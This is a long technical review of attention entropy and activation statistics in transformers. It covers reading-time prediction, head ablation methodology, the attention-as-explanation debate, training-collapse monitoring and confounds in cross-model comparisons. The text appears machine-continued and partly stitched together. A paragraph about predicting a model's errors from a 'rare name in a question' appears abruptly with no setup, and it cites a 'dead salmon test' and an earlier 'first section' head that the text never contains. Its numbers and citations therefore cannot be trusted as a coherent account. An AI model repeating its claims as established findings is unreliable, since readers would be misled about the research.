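Some of the best evidence that attention entropy predicts reading difficulty beyond surprisal comes from relative clauses. People read "called" more slowly in "the firemen that the residents called" than in "the firemen that called the residents". Surprisal has trouble explaining this, because readers can already tell the structure of the clause from "the residents" before they reach the verb. In a 2025 paper, Ryu and Lewis found that GPT-2's attention entropy differs between the two verbs in the direction that matches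 reading times, while its surprisal does not.

*Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (Dotlačil and Takmaz, 2026) found the same result in a different kind of transformer, NRGPT, which applies the same block repeatedly, with each pass designed to lower a quantity called energy. The study compared 24 sentence pairs with equal numbers of tokens. In the harder version, entropy and surprisal were higher at different words. Entropy was clearly higher at the verb (t = 12.8), where surprisal did not differ (t = 0.1), and surprisal was much higher at the first word of "the residents" (t = 15.8), where entropy did not differ (t = −0.3). But the harder version also has one more noun before the verb, so a head that attends to every earlier noun would show the same entropy difference without retrieving the subject.

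Oh and Schuler tested entropy on ordinary text with the Natural Stories corpus, which records how long 181 people took to read each word of ten stories, pressing a key to see the next word. They used half of the 770,102 reading times to fit their regressions, a quarter to choose the best version of each attention measure, and the last quarter for a single test.

An increase of one standard deviation in normalized entropy was associated with a 6.87 ms longer reading time, compared with 2.56 ms for surprisal in the same regression. Controlling for word frequency and surprisal was necessary because the attention measures correlated with them at about 0.5 and 0.3. However, Oh and Schuler split the data by combinations of reader and sentence, so the final test used new readings of the same ten stories used for fitting. Holding out whole stories would be a stricter test.

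The effect did not appear in the Dundee corpus, which records the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. The estimate had the wrong sign, which Oh and Schuler attribute to a regression that failed to converge properly. The amount by which attention weights change from one word to the next predicted reading times in both corpora. In Natural Stories, this measure had a correlation of 0.90 with entropy and did not significantly improve predictions beyond it. It is therefore hard to tell from these data whether readers slow down where the model's attention is diffuse or where it shifts.

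A follow-up, *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025), used the same stories with more controls, including the frequency of two- and three-word sequences. It compared an ordinary transformer with a Transformer Grammar, which builds a sentence's syntactic tree and represents each finished phrase as one vector. Entropy had the expected effect in both models, and each model's entropy improved the fit beyond what the other's achieved. The Transformer Grammar's entropy helped more, raising the log-likelihood by 96.3, compared with 35.2 for the ordinary transformer's. But the Transformer Grammar received the correct tree for each sentence, which readers have to work out while reading.

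These gains are statistically significant but small. Across 724,883 reading times, they correspond to about 0.03% and 0.01% of the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained (calculated for this report). Individual reading times are very noisy, so even a perfect theory of retrieval would explain only a small part of their variance.

The table includes the tests that Dotlačil and Takmaz ran with raw entropy from GPT-2's last layer. Effects are per standard deviation of entropy.

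| Study | Reading data | Model | Entropy | Effect of higher entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Schuler | Natural Stories, key presses | GPT-2 | normalized | 6.87 ms slower |
| Oh and Schuler | Dundee, eye movements | GPT-2 | normalized | not significant |
| *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* | Natural Stories, key presses | Transformer | normalized | 1.77 ms slower |
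| *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* | Natural Stories, key presses | Transformer Grammar | normalized | 2.91 ms slower |
| Dotlačil and Takmaz | Natural Stories, key presses | GPT-2 | raw | faster |
| Dotlačil and Takmaz | UCL, key presses | GPT-2 | raw | slower |
| Dotlačil and Takmaz | UCL, eye movements | GPT-2 | raw | faster |

For the same stories and the same layer of GPT-2, higher normalized entropy predicts slower reading, while higher raw entropy predicts faster reading. The studies also differ in other ways, such as how they weight the heads' attention and model delayed effects. One possible reason for the reversal is that people speed up as they get into a text, quickly at first and then more gradually. Raw entropy can rise in a similar curve because its maximum over N tokens is ln N, and a linear control for word position would not remove that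 curve.

Surprisal and raw GPT-2 attention entropy were the best-fitting combination of predictors for the UCL eye-movement data, but the effect of entropy was opposite to what the theory behind the measure predicts. Dotlačil and Takmaz treat this as a problem for entropy-based accounts of reading.

### From prediction to computation

GPT-2's attention entropy predicts reading times because some properties of the text affect both, and the regressions suggest that these properties go beyond word length, frequency and surprisal. The words where the effect occurs give the retrieval theory some support. Readers often have to retrieve a subject when they reach a verb, and the Transformer Grammar's entropy improved predictions at several kinds of verb more than the ordinary transformer's did. The ordinary transformer's entropy did better at possessive pronouns, which also refer back to earlier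 words.

A common cause is just as plausible for correctness. A rare name in a question could spread attention more widely and also make the model less likely to know the answer, without the spread causing the error. The results from the question alone make a common cause more likely, since the regression predicts an error before the model has written any of its answer. A simple control would be to predict one model's errors from another model's attention entropies on the same questions. If the predictions were nearly as good, the signal would mostly reflect the questions rather than the state of the model answering them.

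A score that predicts errors on the relevant kind of question is useful for deciding which answers a person should check, even if we don't know why it predicts them, though it may not carry over to another model. Chuang and colleagues used a linear mapping between heads to apply a detector trained on the 7B Llama model to the 13B version. Its AUROC on new questions was 0.806, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained on the 13B model itself.

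A regression alone can't support a claim about computation, because it can extract information that the model never uses. Researchers can silence the heads identified by their entropy, as Takmaz and colleagues did, or change the spread of attention directly while keeping the question the same. If diffuse attention causes errors, sharpening attention in the relevant heads should correct some of those errors.

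## Intervening on what the statistic singles out

A researcher can remove a head, sharpen its attention or move its attention to other tokens. Each intervention tests something different, and removing a head doesn't test the statistic used to select it.

### What attention weights leave out

A token with a large attention weight may contribute little to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at token i as

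y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Token j's contribution has length α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. Their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the token with a quarter of the weight contributes five times as much (own arithmetic).

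Such differences are common in BERT. Across 992 Wikipedia extracts, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between attention weight and vector length for the separator token, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The heads that attend most to the separator therefore tend to get very short vectors from it, which supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that this attention is a way to do nothing. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights did not consistently differ. Attention entropy reflects neither effect because it depends only on the weights.

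Vector lengths still don't measure influence on the answer. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out, another head can add the opposite vector, and later layers may not use the result. Measuring influence requires changing the head's output and running the rest of the model.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention weights comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which studied BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states, and a classifier predicts from this average.

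Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word and the change in the prediction when the word was deleted. For a BiLSTM on film reviews, the rank correlations were only about 0.37 and 0.30. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65. They suggest that the BiLSTM's correlation is lower because its hidden state at one word can contain information from every other word. Transformers have the same problem, since every layer after the first works with hidden states that already mix tokens.

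Next, they changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the weights suggested that "waste" was the decisive word, but shuffling them at random typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, and often found some that were almost completely different. One exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic from their hospital notes. A few words in the notes clearly indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

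Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the use of alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with components trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace set the alternative weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained adversarial models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.906, against the original's 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. Working models can therefore have alternative weights, but less extreme ones than the earlier search suggested. The original weights were also more useful. A simple network that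 processes each word separately scored 0.905 with its attention fixed to the original model's weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with an adversarial model's weights.

Both papers accept that very different attention weights can accompany the same prediction, so the weights don't give a unique explanation of how the model reached it. They disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes another test from 2019, in which Serrano and Smith removed words until the model's decision changed. Attention weights combined with their gradients identified the important words better than the weights alone.

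*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the dispute rely mainly on experiments, so their conclusions depend on the models and tasks they tested. Studies of current language models can avoid the general question by using attention to find candidate heads and then testing those heads directly, as Takmaz and colleagues did.

### Removing heads or neurons

A convincing ablation study needs several comparisons:

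1. Rank the heads or neurons by the statistic on one dataset, and decide how many to remove.
2. Remove them on a second dataset with different wordings and, ideally, a different version of the task.
3. Repeat the ablation with many random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers and with similar output lengths.
4. Run all the ablations on a control task with similar prompts that shouldn't need the proposed mechanism.
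5. Report the results for several set sizes, since one size may give an unusual result.

The random sets should match the selected set in output length, because removing a long vector disturbs the hidden state more than removing a short one, whatever information the vector carries. A neuron's output length is its activation multiplied by the length of its output weight vector. The sets should also match in layer, since an early head can affect every later layer.

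Suppose that removing the selected heads lowers accuracy by 20 points on the main task and 2 on the control task, while removing random sets of heads lowers it by 4 and 3 points, respectively. The effect specific to these heads and this task is then (20 − 2) − (4 − 3) = 17 points. If accuracy on the control task had also fallen by 20 points, the selected heads would probably do something that many tasks need. The p-value formula from the dead salmon test also applies here, with random sets of heads in place of randomized networks.

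### Off-distribution effects and backup pathways

Removing a component can damage a model even if the component carries no information about the text. Later layers were trained with its usual output, so setting that output to zero can give them inputs unlike any in training. The effect can be large. As described earlier, setting massive activations to zero severely damages a model, but replacing them with their average does no significant harm.

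Replacing a head's output with its average over many texts is usually a better test than zeroing it, because averaging keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part that depends on the text. Another option is to insert the head's output from a different prompt. The head really produces this output, but it may conflict with the rest of the hidden state, so comparing two or three kinds of replacement is safer than relying on one.

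Backup pathways can make ablation miss heads that contribute to an answer. If two heads each supply enough evidence for the right answer, the model still gives it when either one is removed but fails when both are, so testing heads one at a time would miss both. An ablation without an effect therefore shows that the model can produce the answer without that head on those prompts, but the head may still contribute when it is present.

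Retraining gives a model even more opportunity to compensate. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained BiLSTMs whose attention was always uniform. The F1 score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. The small drop on news articles shows that classifying them hardly requires selective attention, but it doesn't show that a model trained with selective attention ignores it.

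### Changing the spread of attention

These ablations remove or replace a head's whole output, so they don't test whether the spread of its attention matters. The table compares them with interventions on the attention weights.

| Intervention | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the output | Everything the head adds | Whether the model needs the head |
| Use the average output | The part that depends on the text | Whether the head's response to this text matters |
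| Change the temperature | The spread of attention, but not the order of the tokens | Whether the spread matters |
| Force uniform attention | The spread and any preference between tokens | Whether selecting tokens matters |
| Shuffle the weights | Which tokens get which weights, but not the entropy | Whether the choice of tokens matters |

Shuffling attention weights doesn't change their entropy, so Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment tested where a model attends, not how widely. Dividing the scores by a temperature T before the softmax changes how widely a head attends but keeps its weights in the same order. This is equivalent to raising each weight to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the weights sum to one. For the head in the first section with weights of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, normalized entropy falls from 0.68 to 0.20 at T = 0.5 and rises to 0.92 at T = 2 (own arithmetic).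 Zayed and colleagues adjusted temperature in this way in their work on gender bias.

Sink tokens complicate the test because changing the temperature also changes their share of the attention. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink and spreads the rest evenly over 100 other tokens. At T = 0.5, the sink's share rises to 0.9999, which practically switches the head off. At T = 2, it falls to 0.23, so the other tokens get 7.7 times as much weight as before (own arithmetic). Any change in the answer could then come from the size of the head's output instead of the spread of its attention. Keeping the sink's share fixed and applying the temperature only to the other tokens avoids this problem.

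Forcing a head to attend uniformly has a similar side effect. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is about a tenth as long as each one (own arithmetic), so the head may add much less to the hidden state. Rescaling its output to the original length would separate the effect of changing the attention pattern from the effect of shrinking the output.

*SPD-MetaFormer Is What You Need for Small-Data Brain Decoding* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested uniform attention in two models that classify brain recordings. The models' learned attention weights were already close to uniform, and forcing them to be exactly uniform during training and evaluation changed average scores by at most 0.36 points. Sharper attention had no consistent benefit either. The models are small and take short inputs, so the result may not apply to language models, but it shows that a trained attention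 layer sometimes does little more than average its inputs.

### Case 1: switching off 25 heads

Takmaz and colleagues chose heads in a Dutch GPT-2 by how much each head's entropy differed between two versions of the stories about Megan's fruit. They tried sets of 5, 10, 25 and 100 heads and describe the results for 25, which is about 6.5% of the model's heads (my calculation, assuming the standard configuration). They first ablated the heads on 144 stories, half of which they had also used to select the heads, but they then tested the heads on two other sets of stories.

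The first of these had 288 stories with two characters and showed the same pattern as before. Surprisal barely changed when the stories had not mentioned the critical word ("apple" in the example), but it did change in the other conditions. In the second set, which used "too" instead of "again", surprisal changed in every condition. Takmaz and colleagues conclude that the heads share a mechanism for encoding coherence, although it may differ between words such as "again" and "too".

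These transfer tests are the strongest part of the evidence, since they show that the heads affect predictions on stories not used to select them. But a simpler mechanism could explain the pattern for "again". The word "apple" has already appeared in every condition except the one that was unaffected. Heads that raise the probability of any word already in the text would produce this result without representing whether Megan really ate an apple.

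Surprisal in a small model from the same study makes this explanation plausible. In GPT-Neo-125M, "an apple" had an average surprisal of 13.3 bits if the story hadn't mentioned an apple, 8.1 if it mentioned one that Megan had not eaten, and 7.1 if she had eaten it. Merely mentioning the apple therefore accounts for about 85% of the reduction (own arithmetic). The last two cases differed much more in the larger GEITje model, at 8.5 and 4.7 bits.

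The results for "too" don't rule out copying either. In the published example, a story about a businesswoman continues with "also a businessman". The usual Dutch words, *zakenvrouw* and *zakenman*, both begin with *zaken*, so the first token of the critical word may have appeared earlier in the text even in the condition without a match.

A good control would remove "again" from the stories and repeat the ablation. If surprisal changed just as much, the heads would be responding to repeated words rather than coherence. As it stands, the study supports the mechanistic claim that the heads help the model predict the critical word, but not a mechanistic claim about entropy, because the ablation left the attention weights unchanged.

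### Case 2: training on tokens sorted by entropy

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model writes a solution and receives a reward if the final answer is correct. This reward determines the updates for all the tokens in the solution. Li, Wu and colleagues intervened on this training by sorting the tokens of each solution by attention entropy and training Qwen3-8B-Base on only some of them. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

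| Tokens used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 33.70 |
| 20% with the lowest attention entropy | 31.72 |
| 20% with the highest attention entropy | 22.10 |
| High prediction entropy | 34.35 |
| All, reweighted by entropy in layer 8 | 37.40 |
| All, reweighted by entropy in layer 20 | 37.15 |
| All, reweighted by entropy in layer 31 | 37.35 |

Training on the low-entropy tokens was stable but stopped improving earlier. Training on the high-entropy tokens collapsed in five of eight runs. The other three runs averaged 35.80, which is better than training on all tokens but excludes the failures. Li, Wu and colleagues treat this average only as a sign that the high-entropy tokens contain something useful.

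Token position alone doesn't reproduce the pattern. Training only on the beginning of each solution largely failed, and training only on the end was weaker than training on all tokens. The entropy of the next-token prediction doesn't explain the pattern either. Its correlation with attention entropy was −0.19 across 97,995 tokens, so the two share less than 4% of their variance (own arithmetic), and training on tokens with high prediction entropy did about as well as training on all tokens.

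The reweighting kept all the tokens but gave more weight to low-entropy ones early in training and shifted weight towards high-entropy ones later. This raised the average from 34.39 to as much as 37.40. The gain was large compared with the reported variation between runs (0.47 and 0.81) and hardly depended on the layer. Almost half of the gain with layer 8 came from one benchmark, Minerva, where accuracy rose by 5.7 points (own arithmetic).

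The similar results for three distant layers have two possible explanations. Entropy may pick out much the same tokens in each layer, or unequal, changing weights may help no matter which tokens get them. Shuffling the weights among each solution's tokens would distinguish between these explanations, but the main results don't include that comparison.

This case supports the claim that attention entropy identifies groups of tokens that behave differently in training, even after accounting for position and prediction entropy. Attention entropy is also useful in practice if the gain holds up in other models. But the experiments changed how much each token counted in training, not its attention, so they don't show that diffuse attention makes training unstable.

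### Case 3: parallel context encoding

The third case comes closest to testing entropy itself. Parallel context encoding saves computation by splitting a long text into pieces and processing each one without access to the others. The question at the end can still attend to every piece. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only with full attention.

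As the number of pieces grew, performance fell and the entropy of the final tokens' attention rose. The correlation between entropy and performance was about 0.95. Text length can't explain this at a given context length, because the final tokens can attend to the same number of tokens however many pieces there are. But splitting the text also changes the tokens' position codes, shortens their key vectors, adds a sink at the start of each piece and prevents the pieces from exchanging information. Any of these could lower performance while entropy also rises.

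Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that correlation doesn't establish causation, and they tried two ways of reducing entropy. One put the same short instruction before every piece to act as a shared sink. The other let the final tokens attend only to the pieces with the highest attention scores. The table shows results for texts of 8,000 tokens, using the best selection setting for each kind of task.

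| | Learning from examples | Questions about documents | Finding inserted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 66.0 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| 64 pieces | 10.8 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| 64 pieces with selection | 36.2 | 49.5 | 24.9 |
| Share of the loss recovered (own arithmetic) | 46% | 61% | 25% |

Selection clearly helps but recovers only part of the loss, even though it sometimes reduces entropy below that of full attention. Lower entropy is also not always better. When learning from examples, the model scored 26.0 with one selected piece and 36.0 with five. For finding inserted facts, two pieces worked better than one or five.

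In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the keys from full attention but kept the values from parallel encoding. This should bring the attention weights closer to normal, yet outside language modelling it didn't always do better than the entropy-reducing methods. Some of the damage must therefore come from the value vectors, which attention weights don't measure.

Selection removes irrelevant text as well as reducing entropy. Choosing the same number of pieces at random would reduce entropy similarly but often discard the answer. Lowering the temperature would concentrate attention without excluding any piece. Comparing these two interventions with selection would show how much of the benefit comes from concentrating attention and how much from finding the right text.

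The study provides strong evidence that entropy tracks the damage from parallel encoding. The evidence that entropy helps cause the damage is weaker, because both methods changed other things along with entropy. The model was also in an unfamiliar situation, so the result doesn't show that variation in entropy has the same effect in normal use.

### Scores for one function

Attention entropy can't distinguish between heads that focus on different things. Researchers who have a specific function in mind can measure that function directly.

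An induction head continues a pattern that has appeared before. In the sequence "7 K 3 B 7 K", it attends from the second "K" to the "3" that followed the first one, and makes the model more likely to predict "3" next. To compute an induction score, a researcher repeats a sequence of random tokens and averages the attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token after its earlier occurrence. Attention entropy is near zero for a perfect induction head, a head that always attends to the previous token and a head that attends to a sink, but only the induction head has an induction score near one.

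The first copy also serves as a control, because removing induction heads should make predictions worse only in the second copy, where there is a pattern to continue. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Olsson and colleagues suggesting that these heads may be the mechanism by which models learn from examples in a prompt. Ablations on repeated random tokens don't test this broader claim, which needs separate ablations on tasks with examples.

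Retrieval heads copy information from a long text into the answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes how to find them by inserting a short answer, the "needle", into unrelated passages and asking a question about it. A head retrieves a token if it attends most to that token in the needle while the model is writing the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it retrieves, averaged over texts. If a head retrieves six of a needle's ten tokens, its score for that text is 0.6. Heads that score above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads.

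*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) compares removing the top retrieval heads with removing random non-retrieval heads, a comparison that the Dutch study lacks. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, removing the top retrieval heads sharply reduced the model's ability to find the needle, and it made up answers instead. Removing the random heads had no such effect. The same heads also retrieved information in versions of a model that had been trained further, so the score seems to identify a stable function.

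This intervention gives much stronger evidence for a mechanism than an entropy difference does, partly because the score measures a specific ability that should fail when the heads are removed. However, the needle test is used both to select the heads and to measure the damage, so an effect on other tasks that require finding information would be more informative. Heads must also copy word for word to score highly, so the score could miss heads that help a model paraphrase or combine facts.

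Entropy is still useful for finding candidate heads when nobody knows which function to look for. The next step is to define a score for the suspected function. In the Dutch stories, the score could be the attention from "again" to the fruit Megan ate, minus the attention to the fruit she didn't eat. A head that tracks what happened should attend more to the eaten fruit whichever one comes first, while a head that only copies earlier words should show no such difference. If removing the first kind of head changed the predictions and removing the second kind did not, the claim about coherence would be much more convincing.

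## Comparing models and choosing among them

An ablation compares a model with an altered copy of itself, so the tokenizer, the architecture and nearly all the weights stay the same. Separately trained models share less, so a difference in their attention entropy or activation sparsity can come from anything they don't share. The table orders comparisons by how much each holds fixed.

| Models compared | What stays the same | What can move the statistics without a difference in task processing |
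|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | Architecture, tokenizer, starting weights | Growth of the weights, changes to the learning rate or text length during training |
| Seeds of one recipe | Everything except the random starting weights and data order | Chance, for instance in how strong a sink forms |
| Sizes in one family | Usually the tokenizer and general design | Width, depth, head count, amount of training |
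| Different families | Sometimes only the test texts | All of the above, plus mask, tokenizer, attention window, gates, activation function and training length |

### Checkpoints of one run

The best-supported use of attention entropy is monitoring a single training run for signs that it may fail. In entropy collapse, a head's attention narrows until nearly all the weight is on one token, and the training loss often begins to oscillate or diverge.

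*QUEST* (2026), which proposes a modified form of attention, explains how this can happen. The length of a token's query vector multiplies all of that token's attention scores, so a longer query makes its attention sharper. A longer key gives its token more weight in other tokens' attention. If attending to a token lowers the loss, training can lengthen both vectors, and longer keys can cause the queries to grow further.

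The fixed-score head described earlier, which scores one token 5 points above all the others, has an entropy of 6.40 nats with 1,000 visible tokens. Doubling the query vector's length doubles the gap to 10, and the entropy falls to 0.48. Doubling the length again lowers the entropy to 0.00004. At that point training can hardly shift the head's attention to other tokens, because the derivative of the largest weight with respect to its own score has fallen from 0.11 to 0.000002 (own arithmetic).

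Experiments that limit the scores support this explanation. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes a stress test in which the learning rate was deliberately set too high. Training failed at step 884 with a method that clips large scores, but remained stable with query–key normalization, which rescales queries and keys before taking their dot product. *TQL* (2026) reports that methods that limit the scores raised both attention entropy and performance in transformers that learn to estimate future rewards. Because these methods act on the scores, their results are evidence that growing scores cause the failure, and low entropy may be only a symptom.

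A collapse in attention doesn't show where the fault began. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, studied small models that train normally in 16-bit arithmetic and then suddenly fail. Rounding errors in the MLP gradients led to the same runaway growth in the query weights as errors inside attention. In a test with a fault inside attention, they replaced the faulty gradients in one part of the network with accurate ones. Correcting only the queries and keys prevented collapse in all eight runs, across four architectures, but seven of eight runs still collapsed when they corrected only the MLPs (own count).

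Xie and colleagues also built a controller that monitors attention scores, rather than entropy, and switches on query–key normalization when the scores become extreme. It prevented failure in every run set aside for this test, whereas cutting the learning rate at the same moment did not.

Other recent work also measures quantities closer to the cause of instability. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, report that developers of frontier models track instability with attention entropy and the largest attention score. But they consider such indicators computationally demanding to obtain or hard to connect to a particular fault. In a large run, extracting the scores from a fused attention kernel adds too much overhead. Huang and colleagues instead track recent changes in the query and key weights. In one run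 with an injected fault, this measure became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise.

Query–key normalization makes collapse less likely, but monitoring can still be necessary. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a transformer for data tables, reports a run in which the normalization included learned multipliers. Those multipliers kept growing while the loss stayed almost constant, and the gradients grew only later. The released model's normalization omits the multipliers.

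A team that wants to monitor entropy can run a small, fixed set of texts through the model at regular intervals instead of measuring entropy at every step. The intervals have to be short. In the untreated runs of Xie and colleagues' main reproduction, collapse came between steps 700 and 1,400, so a check every 1,000 steps could miss the warning.

The team should also record each head separately, because if one of 144 heads falls from 2 nats to 0, the average falls by only 0.014 nats (own arithmetic). A sudden fall compared with the head's own history or with a healthy run is the warning sign. A low value alone is not, since many healthy heads have one.

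### Seeds of one recipe

Runs that differ only in their random seed show how much a statistic varies by chance. Rizwan and colleagues trained models with about one million parameters to find a value hidden among filler tokens. Three runs of the same softmax model, each with a different seed, put 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of their attention on the first token. If a head spread its remaining attention evenly over 95 other tokens, raising the first token's share from 8.9% to 45.5% would reduce the head's normalized entropy from 0.97 to 0.69 (own arithmetic).

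Variation between seeds makes it hard to detect the effect of an architectural change. Adding a gate to each head's output lowered the average sink share from 0.316 to 0.261, a result Rizwan and colleagues call inconclusive. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.198 and 0.175, so a study would need about 180 seeds of each design for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size (own arithmetic). Larger models may vary less, but developers usually release only one seed of each model, so outsiders can't measure the variation.

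The training objective had a much clearer effect on the sink share. When Rizwan and colleagues scored only the final answer instead of the prediction at every position, the average sink share fell from 0.316 to 0.049, and the result was nearly the same across the three seeds. Despite this roughly sixfold drop, the share of correct answers hardly changed, at 33.3% compared with 32.0%. This is a weak test of ability, though, because both figures are only modestly above the 25% that a model would reach by returning any of the values in the text.

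### Variants and sizes in one family

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on texts of different lengths, from 256 to 8,192 tokens. They then compared the models' attention entropy on texts of equal length. Models trained on longer texts had lower entropy at every evaluation length.

Lower entropy did not mean a better model. Of the six models, the one with the lowest entropy had the second-worst perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal, which is lower for models that predict text better). Perplexity fell from 18.51 with training texts of 256 tokens to 14.51 with 2,048, but was 16.30 with 8,192.

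One explanation for the lower entropy is that long texts require larger differences between scores. A head needs a gap of 7.7 points between one token's score and the others to keep 90% of its weight on that token when 256 tokens are visible, and 11.2 points when 8,192 are. On a text of 256 tokens, a head that has learned the larger gap has an entropy of 0.04 nats, compared with 0.88 for a head that has learned the smaller one (own arithmetic). Both heads put most of their weight on the same token, so the lower entropy would reflect the length of the training texts rather than a different way of doing the task.

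Muhtar and colleagues kept the amount of computation constant, so the model trained on the longest texts took 1/32 as many training steps as the one trained on the shortest (own arithmetic). We therefore cannot attribute the change in entropy to length alone. However, attention usually becomes more focused as training continues, so fewer steps would more likely have raised the entropy than lowered it.

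Lengthening the evaluation text can have the opposite effect from lengthening the training texts. When Rizwan and colleagues tested their softmax model on longer texts than it had seen in training, its average entropy rose from 1.63 nats at 96 tokens to 3.76 at 768, or from about 45% to about 66% of the maximum under a causal mask (own arithmetic). A comparison between models therefore needs to report both training and evaluation lengths.

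Design choices also affect activation statistics that depend on scale. Muhtar and colleagues compared a model in which every head has its own keys and values with one in which all heads share them. Sharing halved the variance of the entries in the last layer's output, while perplexity stayed almost the same (14.52 and 14.47). If the entries are Gaussian with mean zero, halving the variance raises the fraction with magnitude below a small fixed threshold by about 41% (own arithmetic). The model with shared keys and values would then look sparser, even though the two predict text almost equally well.

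Comparing models of different sizes raises the same problem, because Muhtar and colleagues found that this variance grows with the number of layers. Critical sparsity avoids the dependence on scale, but it tends to rise with model size, so a difference in critical sparsity may reflect little more than a difference in size. In a family where both a statistic and accuracy increase with size, the two will correlate even if the statistic provides no information beyond the parameter count.

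### Different families

Between families, many differences in design can change a statistic at once. The examples in the table use invented values and are own arithmetic.

| Difference | What it can do to the statistic | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Early tokens in a decoder see fewer tokens than in an encoder | Measure at the last token |
| Tokenizer | A head that attends to one word has an entropy of 0 if the word is one token and 1.10 nats if it is three | Add up the weights of each word's tokens first |
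| Head count | If four heads have an entropy of 2 nats and the rest 0, the average is 0.67 with 12 heads and 0.25 with 32 | Report the spread across heads |
| Attention window | In a text of 8,000 tokens, the maximum is 8.99 nats with full attention and 6.93 with a window of 1,024 | Compare layers of the same type |
| Sinks and gates | With 100 other tokens attended to evenly, entropy is 0.79 nats if a sink has 90% of the weight and 4.57 if it has 5% | Report the sink's share separately |
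| Query–key normalization | Limits how sharp attention can become | Compare models that treat queries and keys alike |
| Activation function | ReLU produces exact zeros and SiLU rarely does | Use critical sparsity |
| Width | The same share of active neurons is a larger number in a wider layer | Report the share and the number |
| Training length | Longer training texts can lower entropy | Match it where possible |

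Query–key normalization limits the size of attention scores. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes it as widely adopted, but its effect is easy to miss because it is a detail of the architecture. Suppose queries and keys have 128 entries, and the model scales each to a root mean square of 1 with no learned multipliers. After the usual division by √128, no score can exceed 11.3 in absolute value (own arithmetic). A model without this normalization has no such limit. The paper proposes an alternative that encodes the length of the input differently. Models with it reached a lower loss than models with or without query–key normalization and gave less attention to the first token. Because the design changes both a model's quality and its attention statistics, a correlation between them in such a comparison would not show that one can predict the other elsewhere.

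Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) are unusually careful about these confounds in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. They fine-tuned a decoder, an encoder-decoder and a mixture-of-experts model to transform coloured grids according to a hidden rule. For the decoder and the mixture-of-experts model, they measured self-attention from the test grid's tokens over the prompt. For the encoder-decoder, they measured attention from the first output position to the test grid only.

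Nishat and colleagues note that these measurements have different maximums. If the prompt has 4,000 tokens and the test grid has 600, the maximums are 8.29 and 6.40 nats, so a value of 5 nats is 60% of the first and 78% of the second (this report's arithmetic). Dividing by the maximum would still not make the values equivalent, because the measurements also concern different kinds of attention. Nishat and colleagues decline to draw general conclusions about architecture because they tested few tasks and the models differ in other ways, including training data, tokenizer, context length and total size.

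They also blocked attention from parts of the prompt to see how the answer's probability changed. The encoder-decoder often had diffuse attention to the test grid but clearly depended on the worked examples. Its entropy did not reflect this dependence because it was measured only over the test grid.

In the study, which model was more accurate depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. With one example, the encoder-decoder solved 43.6% of the tasks and the decoder 36.7%. With four, the encoder-decoder solved 23.4% and the decoder 51.9%. A statistic measured once per model can match at most one of these rankings, so researchers have to specify the task and prompt format for which they are choosing a model.

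Routing entropy, a related statistic for mixture-of-experts models, measures how evenly a router spreads its probability over the experts for each token. Huang and colleagues found averages between 49% and 94% of the maximum in nine publicly available models, so values can vary widely between models that work. For both routing entropy and attention entropy, a value that would be alarming in one model can be normal in another, and a threshold from one training run may not suit a different architecture.

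### Two attempts at model selection

The six-model study discussed earlier recommended models without measuring their performance. Two other projects compared internal statistics with performance. One measured hidden states and output probabilities and the other only hidden states, so neither used attention entropy or neuron sparsity.

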